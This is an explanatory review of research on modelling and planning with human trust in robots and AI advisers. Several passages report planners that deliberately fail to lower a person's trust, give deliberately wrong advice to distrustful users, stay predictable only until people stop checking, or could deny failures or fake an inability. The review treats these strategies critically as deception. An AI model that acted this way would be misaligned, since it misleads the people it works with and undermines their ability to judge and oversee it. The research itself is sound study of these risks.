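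*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) provides evidence on runs of good or bad advice. In the study, 205 people each saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, with an AI's answer and explanation for each. The AI was right on ten questions and wrong on thirty. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Their ratings differed by 0.37 points depending on whether the current answer was right, but by only 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer had been right. Participants were rating how far they would rely on one particular answer, and a person can reject an answer without revising their opinion of the system, so the result does not necessarily contradict continuity, although it appears to.

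The differences were much larger after longer runs. Mean trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one answer that the participant had rated 3 or lower, and 4.2 after one rated 5 or higher. After ten such ratings in a row, the means were about 2.0 and above 5.8. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the runs, because Fan and colleagues define a run by the participant's own ratings, and someone who gives ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings anyway. Over the whole sequence, in which three quarters of the answers were wrong, mean trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5.

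### Measuring trust, and what an override means

Most of these studies measured trust by asking participants to report it, but even a simple question can distort the answer. Xu let participants report changes in trust with buttons for "gained", "lost" and "unchanged", and several found it hard to resist pressing "gained" or "lost".

Reliance and attention are the main alternatives. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, took over from automation they distrusted, and monitored it less when they trusted it more. This gives some support to the idea that a trusted agent is also less likely to get caught, and it is a reason to try to infer trust from where people look. Guo and Yang review work by Lu and Sarter, who inferred trust from how long people's eyes rested on things and how far their gaze travelled, and by Hu and colleagues, who used brain activity and skin conductance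 to classify people as trusting or distrusting. Guo and Yang object that such sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise.

A robot clearing a table will usually have to infer a person's trust from overrides alone, and an override can have several causes. The person may distrust the robot, think the stakes are too high to take any chance, or be confident of doing the job better. Lee and Moray's operators chose between manual and automatic control based on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own skill. An operator might therefore take over because they have become more confident in themselves, even if they trust the automation as much as before.

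In the wine-glass example from the first section, partners with high trust stop the robot 10 per cent of the time and partners with low trust 70 per cent, so a single stop cuts the robot's probability of high trust from 0.5 to 0.125. If half of the high-trust partners are so confident in their own skill that they stop the robot 60 per cent of the time, the stopping rate among all high-trust partners rises to 35 per cent, and the same stop cuts the probability only to 0.33. A robot that ignores self-confidence will waste time on plastic bottles, trying to build trust that its partner already has.

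Xu's model, OPTIMo, also records when supervisors had to steer the drone because the target had changed, so that it doesn't count those overrides as distrust. This helps only with causes the designer has foreseen and the robot can detect. Varying the task can distinguish some of the other causes. A person who stops the robot from carrying a wine glass but lets it carry a cheap tumbler of the same shape is probably worried about the stakes.

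Reliance can also stay the same while trust changes. Xu's participants went through each scenario twice and took over about as often both times, but their trust ratings differed significantly. A robot that inferred trust only from interventions would have missed the change.

### Trust that depends on the task

The models described so far give a person one level of trust for everything the robot does. Soh and colleagues tested this assumption with 32 people in two settings, each with two categories of task. In one setting, a real robot picked up household objects or moved around a room. In the other, a simulated self-driving car parked or dealt with traffic. Each participant watched two demonstrations from one category, either both successful or both failed, and rated their trust in other tasks on a 7-point scale before and after. After the household demonstrations, trust in the observed task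 differed by an average of 0.28 points from trust in a task of the same category, and by 1.78 points from trust in a task of the other category.

Scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with participants' trust in the robot on tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on tasks of the other category. A single trust score therefore predicts trust well when the robot does similar tasks, but much less well when it does a new kind of task.

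Soh and colleagues replace the number with a function $\theta(x)$ that gives the person's trust for each task $x$. Behind it lies a hidden score $f(x)$, which can take any value and which the person never knows exactly. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. It relies on a kernel, a measure of how similar two tasks are:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-(x-x')^{\top}M(x-x')\right).$$

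The model represents each task as a list of numbers derived from the words that describe it, and learns from data a matrix $M$ that determines which differences between tasks matter. The kernel is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for very different ones.

When the robot succeeds or fails at a task, Bayes' rule revises the score for that task, and the kernel spreads the revision to the others. Suppose that lifting a can has a similarity of 0.8 to lifting a bottle, and that driving to the door has a similarity of 0.1. If a first success with the bottle raises the bottle's expected score by 1, it raises the can's by 0.8 and the door's by 0.1. The model then converts scores into trust by

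$$\theta(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2(x)}}\right),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the expected score measured from its starting level, $s^2(x)$ is the remaining uncertainty about it, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the robot's performance, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Trust doesn't transfer equally in both directions between two tasks, even though similarity is symmetric. In the driving study, success at a hard task carried over to easier ones better than the reverse. After participants saw the car succeed at a task, their ratings for easier tasks differed from their rating for the observed task by 1.25 points on average, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. One version of the model captures this by adding imaginary past experiences, fitted to the data, that give people initial doubts about the harder tasks.

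The asymmetry limits how far carrying plastic bottles can earn a robot trust with the wine glass. It also makes it harder for a dishonest agent to build trust on trivial tasks and then abuse it on an important one.

For people whose data was not used to fit the model, the version with imaginary experiences had an average error of 0.161 on the household tasks and 0.176 on the driving tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear rule with a single level of trust had errors of 0.182 and 0.208, so the improvement is modest. Each participant saw only two demonstrations, so the study provides little evidence about how trust spreads over a long relationship. Word descriptions are also a poor substitute for knowledge of the world. For example, one of the fitted models predicted a trust of 0.83 in the household robot's ability to "navigate to the moon".

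### Changes in trust that performance doesn't explain

Trust in a partner may fade even when the partner has done nothing untrustworthy. In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, Collins and Juvina (2021) had 44 people play a version of the trust game with three computer-controlled partners. In each round the participant divided 40 points between themselves and the partners, each of whom returned three points for every point received. One partner was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the last in about one in six. Collins and Juvina's model predicts a small drop in trust whenever a partner is unavailable.

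After round 70, the partners returned, on average, only what they had received. Participants sent fewer points to the partners they had trusted and tried to develop trust with the ones they had distrusted. A count of good and bad experiences would not predict these attempts to develop trust, since none of the partners had given any new reason for it. But the points sent measure reliance, so participants may have been testing these partners without yet trusting them.

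An agent can also gain trust through how it presents its answers. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, participants said they based most of their ratings on the explanation. In those cases, they gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.53 and right answers 4.59, which was not a statistically significant difference. In biology and medicine, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). In mathematics and logic, where they could follow the argument themselves, they trusted wrong answers much less (3.95 against 4.98).

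The Beta model would add 20 to $b$ for every wrong answer. That is correct only if the person notices the error, and Guo and Yang assume that people see how the robot performed right after each task. When people can't check, persuasive wrong answers count as successes. An agent can then raise trust by becoming either more accurate or more convincing, and a model that contains only ability can't distinguish the two.

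In this experiment, explanations in a neutral tone earned more trust than flattering or emotional ones in most subjects. Fan and colleagues also ranked combinations of style, reasoning and evidence by how much more trust they earned for wrong answers than for right ones. Six of the top ten combinations used a neutral tone. Flattery appeared in two of the top ten and four of the bottom ten. The most effective combinations imitated an expert, using citations or statistics in a dispassionate voice.

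This is a narrow test of flattery. The flattering explanations opened with phrases such as "Great question!" and accompanied exam-style questions in which participants had little personal stake. An assistant that agrees with a user's opinions and plans over several months might affect trust very differently.

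## Planning with an estimate of trust

If a robot has one rule for how trust changes and another for what people do at each level of trust, it can plan the sequence of actions that should turn out best. Chen and colleagues built such a planner, called a trust-POMDP, for their table-clearing robot. In most of its plans, the robot earns trust that it deserves, but in one simulated case it does better by dropping things on purpose.

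### When to let the robot try

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which object it is heading for and either leaves it alone or steps in and moves the object. Robot and person share one score:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
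| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot succeeds with probability $p$. Leaving it alone with the glass is worth $3p-9(1-p)$ on average, or $12p-9$, and stepping in is worth 0. The person should therefore let the robot try if $p$ is at least 3/4. For the can, the value is $6p-4$, so the threshold is 2/3. For a bottle, the value is $p$, which is never negative, so the person should let the robot try whatever $p$ is.

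Real people don't switch from one choice to the other exactly at these thresholds, so the trust-behaviour model makes the choice probabilistic. A person with trust $\theta$ puts the robot's chance of success with object $j$ at $p_j$, and leaves the robot alone with probability $P_j$:

$$p_j=S(\gamma_j\theta+\eta_j),\qquad P_j=S\left(p_j\,r^{S}_j+(1-p_j)\,r^{F}_j\right).$$

Here $r^S_j$ and $r^F_j$ are the payoffs for success and failure, $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ are fitted to data, and $S(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. At the threshold, the expected payoff is 0 and $P_j$ is one half. Trust matters most for objects that are expensive to break. If the person's estimate $p_j$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of leaving the robot alone rises from 14 to 86 per cent for the glass, from 40 to 80 per cent for the can, and only from 65 to 71 per cent for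 a bottle.

The formula can't be quite right for bottles, because it implies that a person certain the robot will succeed would still stop it 27 per cent of the time, despite gaining nothing by stepping in.

### Fitting the model and computing a plan

To fit both rules, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got usable data from 222. Each participant watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, saw what happened, and answered four questions about trust on a 7-point scale. In one session of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it failed with high probability.

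The trust dynamics model is linear with Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\alpha_e\,\theta_t+\beta_e,\ \sigma_e^2\right).$$

The outcome $e$ records both the object and what happened to it, so a success with a bottle has different coefficients from a success with the glass. The model treats the questionnaire score as a noisy reading of $\theta$. In the fitted model, successes raise trust and failures lower it, more so when trust is high, as in the Beta model. When the person steps in, trust stays the same or falls slightly. The team also gets no points for the object, and the robot gets no chance to raise trust by succeeding.

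The data only weakly support including trust in the model of behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one in which people's estimates of the robot's ability never change. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the choices people actually made, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. Higher is better, so the model with trust fits better, but it also has at least three more parameters. Akaike's criterion, a standard correction for complexity, deducts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, which would leave the two models about level. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values in both models to large differences between users.

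The planning model rounds trust to the seven levels of the questionnaire. The robot's belief is a list of seven probabilities, one for each level, which the robot revises after every move. There are infinitely many such lists, so no planner can compute the best action for each one separately. The planning program, SARSOP, samples the beliefs that a robot could reach by acting well and concentrates its calculations on them. With a discount factor of 0.99, it returns a policy that gives an action for each combination of belief and remaining objects.

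### Bottles first

If the robot never fails, the computed policy takes the bottles first and leaves the glass until last. Suppose, as an invented example, that three successful bottles raise a person's estimate for the glass from 0.6 to 0.8. The chance that the person lets the robot move the glass without intervening then rises from 14 to 65 per cent, which is worth about 1.5 points. Discounting reduces the glass's value by only about 4 per cent if the robot moves it fifth instead of first. The robot gives up almost nothing to build trust, because it has to move the bottles anyway.

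Chen and colleagues tested this policy against a myopic robot, which assumed that people's willingness to step in never changes and so went for the most valuable object first. Both robots always succeeded, and neither had access to the questionnaire answers. Online, with 201 participants, teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = .006), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass than they did with the myopic robot. With a real robot and 20 participants, teams in the trust-POMDP group again scored higher (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = .004). Nobody in that group stopped the robot from taking the can, and interventions on the glass were 71 per cent lower, though these percentages are rough because each group had only ten people.

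These experiments are better evidence for moving the objects in that order than for estimating trust. A robot programmed to always start with the cheap objects would probably have done about as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. Estimating trust should matter more when people's initial trust varies widely, because the robot could then start with the glass when someone already trusts it.

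Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though one group stepped in far less. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by a primacy effect, in which people give a performer more credit for early successes. Some participants let the myopic robot take the glass at the start, and their trust rose more than it would have later. Those large gains offset the smaller ones of participants who had stepped in. The explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also means that the trust-POMDP only needed enough trust by the time the robot reached for the glass, rather than more trust overall.

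*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) applies the same idea to a series of tasks. Its robot acts as people expect early in the relationship, then uses the trust it has built to carry out more efficient plans that may puzzle them. If the robot and the person want the same thing, the person also benefits from those plans. But an adviser who stays honest only until the client stops checking follows the same timing. The two cases differ in the reward, not in the trust dynamics.

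### Failing on purpose

Next, Chen and colleagues asked what the planner would do with a robot that breaks the glass 90 per cent of the time. Leaving such a robot alone with the glass is worth $12\times0.1-9$, or −7.8 points, so the team does better if the person steps in. The planner now sends the robot to the glass first. People trust the robot least before it has moved anything, so they are most likely to stop it then.

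They then let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, the robot infers that trust is already low and doesn't fail on purpose. If the person leaves it alone, the robot infers that trust is high. It then drops the bottles on purpose and reaches for the glass last, when the person is likely to take over.

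Cutting the reward for bottles makes this plan much more attractive, because dropping all three forfeits 0.9 points instead of 3. With 7.8 points at stake, the plan is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the person leaving the robot alone with the glass by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 38 at the original reward. These figures ignore the occasions on which the person would have moved a bottle anyway. Deliberate failure is therefore a good plan only when the robot can fail at a task that carries little reward.

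For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximises trust instead of the score. It also starts with the glass. Trust is low then, so the person will probably step in before the robot can break it. If the robot does break the glass, it loses less trust than it would later. This robot can end up well trusted because the person stopped it from showing its main weakness.

Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the performance-maximising robot averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising robot −1.65. The difference is statistically significant (p < .001), but in simulations significance mostly reflects the number of runs. The result shows that a robot can lower the team's score by pursuing trust for its own sake. Both policies did worse than if a person took every object away from the robot, which would score 0 under the same payoffs.

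Chen and colleagues computed all of this from the fitted model and never had people work with a robot that failed on purpose. The model's figures for failure come from participants who watched videos of a failing robot and presumably took the failures as genuine. Someone who sees a robot carry a can successfully and then drop three bottles in a row might suspect a fault or a trick, and the model cannot represent either suspicion.

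The effect of a failure on trust may also depend on whether it repeats earlier ones, which is another reason for caution. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a real robot that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Some participants saw the same failure three times and others saw all three kinds. Repeating one failure reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varying the failures did, perhaps because people could attribute the repeated one to a single cause. The planner's rule for a dropped bottle doesn't account for what the earlier failures were, so three identical drops might lower trust by less than it predicts.

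### Calibration or deception?

Chen and colleagues describe the robot's deliberate failure as calibrating trust. The outcome supports this description, because the person ends up taking the glass, as someone who knew the robot's real abilities would. The robot and the person share the score, so the robot gains nothing at the person's expense and isn't exploiting trust in the sense used here.

The robot can move the bottles without difficulty, so each deliberate drop gives the person false evidence that it can't. The person's estimate of the robot's ability becomes more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles. A model with a single level of trust can't represent this difference. The robot always succeeds with bottles and nearly always fails with glasses, so no single number can be right for both, and "calibrated" has no clear meaning in such a model. If trust depends on the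 task, as in Soh and colleagues' study, the person may conclude only that the robot is bad with bottles. The robot has then misled them without making the glass any safer.

Shared goals make this deception easier to forgive, but it is still deception, because the robot causes a belief that is false according to its own model. Planning stops when the table is clear, so the policy also ignores the harm from the person's low trust the next day, when the robot may have only bottles to carry. If the person discovers that the robot dropped things deliberately, they may lose trust in its integrity as well as its ability, and this model leaves integrity out. The assumption that people won't expect the robot to deceive them is least safe under this policy, because it is the only one that deceives them.

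The strongest defence of deliberate failure is that the robot has no better way to communicate. Chen and colleagues' arm couldn't speak, and they point out that human teammates would say what they can and can't do. By their formula, a person who believed "I break nine glasses out of ten" would leave the robot alone with the glass about 0.04 per cent of the time. The robot could then carry the bottles properly. An accurate warning that people believe therefore gives the team a better score than deliberate failure, and is more honest.

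### Saying it, or asking for help

People seem to make good use of honest warnings. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) analysed data from 140 people who searched buildings with a simulated scout robot. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants also heard how confident the robot was in each judgement, for example 78 per cent.

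Having the faulty robot state its confidence raised the share of correct decisions from 71.9 to 91.9 per cent and the share of successful missions from 52.2 to 97.1 per cent. Participants could learn to ignore the robot when its confidence was low. This worked only because the robot's other sensors sometimes contradicted the camera, which lowered its confidence when it was wrong.

Trust in the faulty robot's ability rose from 4.31 to 6.15 on a 7-point scale, whereas the deliberate drops are meant to lower it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because the added information made it more useful. The result also shows that trust ratings are a limited measure of calibration. Participants who heard confidence levels rated the always-correct robot at 6.18, almost the same as the faulty one, although they had learned when not to follow the faulty one.

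In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, too, robots that acknowledged their failures earned higher ratings than robots that carried on as if nothing had happened. Even a vague admission that something might have gone wrong helped. But constant explanation can overload people, and Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) propose a POMDP that infers a user's trust and preferences to decide when to explain. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* studies apologies, promises, explanations and denials after a failure. Planning over such responses can lead to dishonesty, since a planner that was able to deny its failures and was rewarded only for performance would do so whenever denial restored useful trust.

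Asking for help is another honest option, and a planner can weigh it directly against trying alone. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves while a person supervises. The team scores 3 if the robot succeeds alone, −4 if it fails, 1 if it asks and the person does the job by remote control, and 0 if the person interrupts an attempt. The fitted model has two levels of trust, and in it people let the robot try a hard object 94 per cent of the time when trust is high and 43 per cent when it is low.

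The best policy never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless the robot's probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. The immediate payoffs alone give this threshold. The robot succeeds with 75 per cent of hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 1.25 on average. Asking is worth 1, so an attempt is better only if the person will allow it at least 80 per cent of the time. That requires a probability of high trust of

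$$\frac{0.80-0.43}{0.94-0.43}\approx 0.73.$$

The planner used a discount factor of 0.99, yet looking ahead hardly changed the answer. Trust has little long-run value in this task because asking is such a good alternative. Even when the planner is certain that trust is high, the average score for a hard object rises only from 1 to about 1.18.

In a test with 18 usable participants, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked for help (p = .0007). The fitted model would predict a gap of only a few points, so it may miss some benefit of asking, or the gap in this sample may have been larger by chance. Participants also trusted the robot that asked more, scoring it 50.7 on a trust questionnaire against 44.9 for the other (p = .034). The fitted model only weakly explains this difference, because it gives a request for help with a hard object a 0.13 chance of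 turning low trust into high trust, with an uncertainty of 0.17.

The study also gives reason to doubt that successes with bottles can restore lost trust. In the fitted model, a success with an easy object never restored low trust, while a success with a hard one restored it with probability 0.64, though that figure is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues found that successes with bottles raised trust. The results may differ because their participants were new to the robot, whereas low trust in the shelf task often followed a failure. Easy successes may reassure newcomers but do little for people who have just seen the robot crash into a shelf.

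A person can also interrupt for reasons unrelated to the robot's record. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had supervisors track a target as a second task and added their engagement to the hidden state. Supervisors were more likely to interrupt during hard collections when both their trust and engagement were low. A planner that used both outperformed a baseline for most participants.

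### Calibrating several beliefs at once

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, replace the single level of trust with separate beliefs about what each partner can do. Their model, the TICC-POMDP (for trust, intent and capability calibration), covers a robot that helps a person fill a shopping list it can't see. The full state is

$$\bar{s}=(s,\theta,\psi,\phi).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world and $\theta$ now stands for the person's goal. Both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are sets of running counts of successes and failures, similar to those in the Beta model but separate for each action. The counts in $\psi$ describe what the person can do, and those in $\phi$ describe what the person believes the robot can do.

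The robot has to learn about a person's goals and abilities together because what it believes about one affects what it should infer about the other. Suppose a shopper never picks up corrosive cleaner. A robot that assumes people can do everything will conclude that cleaner isn't on the shopping list. If it knows that the shopper can't handle cleaner, it can allow for the possibility that the shopper wants some, and fetch it.

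Besides the reward for the shopping itself, the robot gets a calibration reward, which measures the overlap between the person's estimate of the robot's ability and the truth. For an action that either succeeds or fails, with a true success probability $p$ and a person's estimate $q$, this comes to

$$\min(p,q)+\min(1-p,1-q)=1-|p-q|.$$

A robot that can never pick up sweets earns a reward of 0.3 if the person thinks it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and 0.9 if the estimate falls to 10 per cent. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size reduce the reward equally, so the robot has no reason to seek trust for its own sake. The reward also discourages the trick with the bottles, because deliberately dropping an object the robot can carry would move the person's estimate away from the truth and lower the reward for that action. The robot could still drop the object if the gain on the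 main task were large enough.

The TICC-POMDP uses deliberate failures to communicate. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot should usually avoid real failures and instead move in a way that shows what it can't do. Their robot hovered over the sweets without picking them up. This signal is honest and needs no speech, so a silent robot arm wouldn't have to drop bottles to warn someone about a glass.

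In a test of the TICC model, 28 people each worked with a Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. The person couldn't pick up cleaner and the robot couldn't pick up sweets. Half of the yellow cups had a fault visible only under ultraviolet light, so the person had a 50 per cent chance of choosing a good one, while the robot had an 80 per cent chance. Each partner had six turns and each list had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone. Half of the participants worked with a robot that used TICC, and half with one that inferred the goal but had no model of abilities and no calibration reward.

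Lee and colleagues found higher rewards with the TICC robot over the last three of five rounds (t(22) = 3.47, p = .002), after excluding four people who failed a consistency check. Participants' beliefs about what the robot could do also became more accurate. They reported more trust in it (p = .037), although they had also learned from it that it couldn't handle sweets. The trust result is less secure than the reward result because trust was the only one of four survey questions to show a significant difference. The comparison also doesn't establish whether the models of ability or the calibration reward contributed more to these results.

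The model assumes that the person follows a fixed policy and takes the robot's displays at face value. Lee and colleagues chose a fixed policy to avoid an endless regress in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. The assumption does little harm when the person and the robot share a shopping list, because the robot would gain nothing by pretending that it can't pick up sweets. But a robot that disliked fetching sweets would have a reason to hover over them and fake that inability.

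### Requirements on trust

Designers can also set limits on trust instead of leaving the planner to trade it off against everything else. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, write such limits in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and in what order. One of their examples concerns a self-driving car that has to visit three junctions, G, J and L. In a simplified notation, the requirement is

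$$(\neg\text{low trust})\ \mathsf{U}\ \Diamond\left(G\wedge\Diamond\left(J\wedge\Diamond\left(L\wedge\text{high trust}\right)\right)\right),$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and". The car must reach the junctions in order without the driver's trust falling too low on the way. On arrival at L, the car's belief must give a probability of at least 0.5 to trust of 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale.

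Ordinary POMDP planners can't handle this requirement directly, because its last part refers to the car's belief, not to a state of the world. Yu and colleagues solve this by tracking how much of the requirement the car has met and adding that record to the state. The planner then looks for the policy most likely to meet the whole requirement. For the route through G, J and L, the highest achievable probability in their model was 0.84.

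In a driving simulator, 21 people took both trust-aware routes computed this way and the shortest routes. The trust-aware routes met the requirements 85 per cent of the time and the shortest routes 77.5 per cent, a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference, so the experiment shows that the method works in practice but not that it reliably outperforms the shortest routes.

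The requirement is for high trust, not calibrated trust. The car influences trust through its choice of route, which determines whether the driver sees it deal with a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. A car that handles trucks badly could meet the requirement by avoiding roads with trucks. That may be sensible driving, but the driver could arrive with high trust in the car without knowing that it has trouble with trucks. The same notation could instead be used to require that the driver's estimate for each kind of incident stay close to the car's real success rate, if the model tracks those estimates separately, as the TICC-POMDP does.

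## Distrustful users and rewards that protect trust

A person who distrusts a robot that moves objects can step in, but if the robot only gives advice, they can either fall back on their own judgement or do the opposite of what it recommends. Guo and colleagues simulated both reactions to advice. They found that a robot gives honest advice when it plans for people to fall back on their own judgement, but gives wrong advice on purpose when it plans for them to do the opposite.

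### Advice at fifteen sites

The simulation adapts the scout-robot task that Wang and colleagues used. A person and a robot search 15 sites, and at each one the robot goes in first and recommends either wearing protective gear or leaving it off. The two share the same costs for lost time and injury, which with the paper's weights come to the following for each site:

| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
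| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The team should therefore wear gear whenever the probability of a threat is above about 0.47. Before the mission, both members receive a report estimating the danger at each site, but the robot's own scan is usually more accurate.

Trust $\theta$ follows the Beta model, with the running totals $a$ and $b$ and the weights of 10 and 20 from earlier. A recommendation counts as a success if it matches what the site contains. (The paper's formulas only make sense if $a$ counts the good experiences, though at one point it describes $a$ as bad experience and $b$ as good.) The person follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$. In the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow it ignores the robot and wears gear with a probability equal to the danger level in the report. In the reverse-psychology model, the person instead does the opposite of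 what the robot recommended.

### When distrust is as useful as trust

Suppose the robot wants a reverse-psychology person to wear gear. If it recommends gear, the person wears it with probability $\theta$. If it recommends against gear, the person wears it with probability $1-\theta$. The robot can therefore get the action it wants with probability

$$\max(\theta,\,1-\theta),$$

which is 0.9 when trust is 0.9 and also when trust is 0.1. The worst level for the robot is 0.5, where the person's choice is a coin toss whatever the robot recommends.

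A person with totals of (50, 100) has a trust of 0.33. If the robot is sure there is a threat at a site, honest advice gets this person to put on protective gear one time in three, at an average cost of 93.7. Wrong advice gets them to put it on two times in three, at an average cost of 77.3. Wrong advice also makes the next round easier, because it lowers trust to 0.29, where the person does the opposite of what the robot advises 71 per cent of the time. Honest advice would raise trust to 0.375, closer to 0.5, where advice makes no difference to what the person does. The robot therefore keeps giving wrong advice, and trust keeps falling.

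The robot even gives wrong advice to some people whose trust is slightly above 0.5. A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, so lowering trust is the quickest way to move it away from the middle. At the last site, later trust no longer matters, so the robot gives wrong advice if trust is below 0.5 and honest advice if it is above.

Over a long mission in this simulation, the robot can control a person who distrusts it better than one who trusts it. The simulation spreads danger levels evenly between 0 and 1, so even a robot that knows each level exactly can predict the threat only 75 per cent of the time. Because failures count double, trust in an honest robot settles at 0.60. If the robot always recommends the opposite of what it expects to be right, it is correct 25 per cent of the time and trust settles at 0.14, so the person does the opposite of its advice 86 per cent of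 the time.

This does not work on a person who follows the disuse model. When that person ignores the robot, the recommendation has no effect, and when they follow it, wrong advice produces the wrong action. If the report puts the danger at 0.5 and trust is again 0.33, the two costs above swap, to 77.3 for honest advice and 93.7 for wrong advice. High trust is also valuable for later sites, because the planner assumes that the robot will judge danger better than the report does. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the report as the better guide to danger, low trust became more valuable than high trust, because the team did better if the person ignored the robot.

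In the two-state model of the adviser and the client, a patient adviser had more reason to be honest because a distrusting client bought nothing. A robot that uses reverse psychology loses nothing when the person distrusts it, so planning further ahead gives it more reason to lower trust. This isn't exploiting trust in the sense used here, since the robot shares the person's losses and its wrong advice protects them. But the advice protects them only if the robot is right about how they react to it.

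### A bonus for gaining trust

To correct the deliberate wrong advice, Guo and colleagues added a term to the task reward $R_m$:

$$R_t(k)=R_m(k)+\lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(\text{trust rises at site }k),\qquad \lambda(k)=\frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if trust rises and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. At a trust of 0.33, wrong advice saves at most about 16 points in the current round, so the early bonus can outweigh that saving. The bonus is meant to make the robot build trust at the start, until trust is high enough that the task reward alone makes honest advice the better choice.

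In this simulation, trust rises exactly when the recommendation turns out to be correct. The "trust-seeking" bonus therefore rewards the robot for correct recommendations, and the robot can't earn it by being charming or hiding its mistakes.

The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and people who start with a trust of 0.33. Rewards are negative because they are penalties, so a number closer to zero is better.

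| Robot | Reward if people do the opposite | Reward if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, expects the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Trust-seeking reward, expects the opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Task reward, expects own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If people really do the opposite, the trust-seeking bonus loses the team 65 points and raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, still barely above the starting level. With a robot that was honest throughout, trust would end at about 0.48, as the last row shows. Final trust also varied more between missions with the bonus than with either task-reward robot. This suggests that in some missions trust passed 0.5 and the robot stayed honest, while in others the bonus shrank before trust reached 0.5.

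When people start with a trust of 0.67, the bonus changes little. The reward goes from −798 to −801, a difference small enough to be sampling error, and final trust rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Even without the bonus, the robot is honest with these people unless a run of bad luck lowers their trust below the midpoint.

In the first row, distrustful people use their own judgement. A robot that assumes reverse psychology, expecting them to do the opposite of what it advises, scores −809, while a robot with the right model scores −711. The first robot gives deliberately wrong advice, which misleads the people who follow it. Assuming that people use their own judgement when they actually do the opposite lowers the score by a similar amount, from −768 to −878.

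A designer who doesn't know how people will react could compare the rows for different mixes of the two kinds of people. The honest robot in the last row has the best average when fewer than 47 per cent of people do the opposite, and above that the manipulative robot in the first row is best. The trust-seeking robot is never best on task reward. It limits the loss from guessing people's reactions wrong, but a designer who wants honest advice can get more of it by assuming disuse.

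### Do distrustful people do the opposite?

There is little evidence that people react to machines they distrust with reverse psychology. Guo and colleagues had no human data of their own and cite one study, in which MacDonald, Nail and Harper asked whether people use reverse psychology on each other, arguing against what they want in the hope that the listener will resist. We can't infer from people's use of this tactic how often it works, much less that someone who distrusts a robot will do the opposite of what it advises.

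Psychologists have better evidence for reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) draw on this research to build simulated listeners, some of whom resist perceived pressure however good the argument is. But reactance is a response to pressure, so someone may feel it toward an adviser they trust and not toward a robot they consider incompetent.

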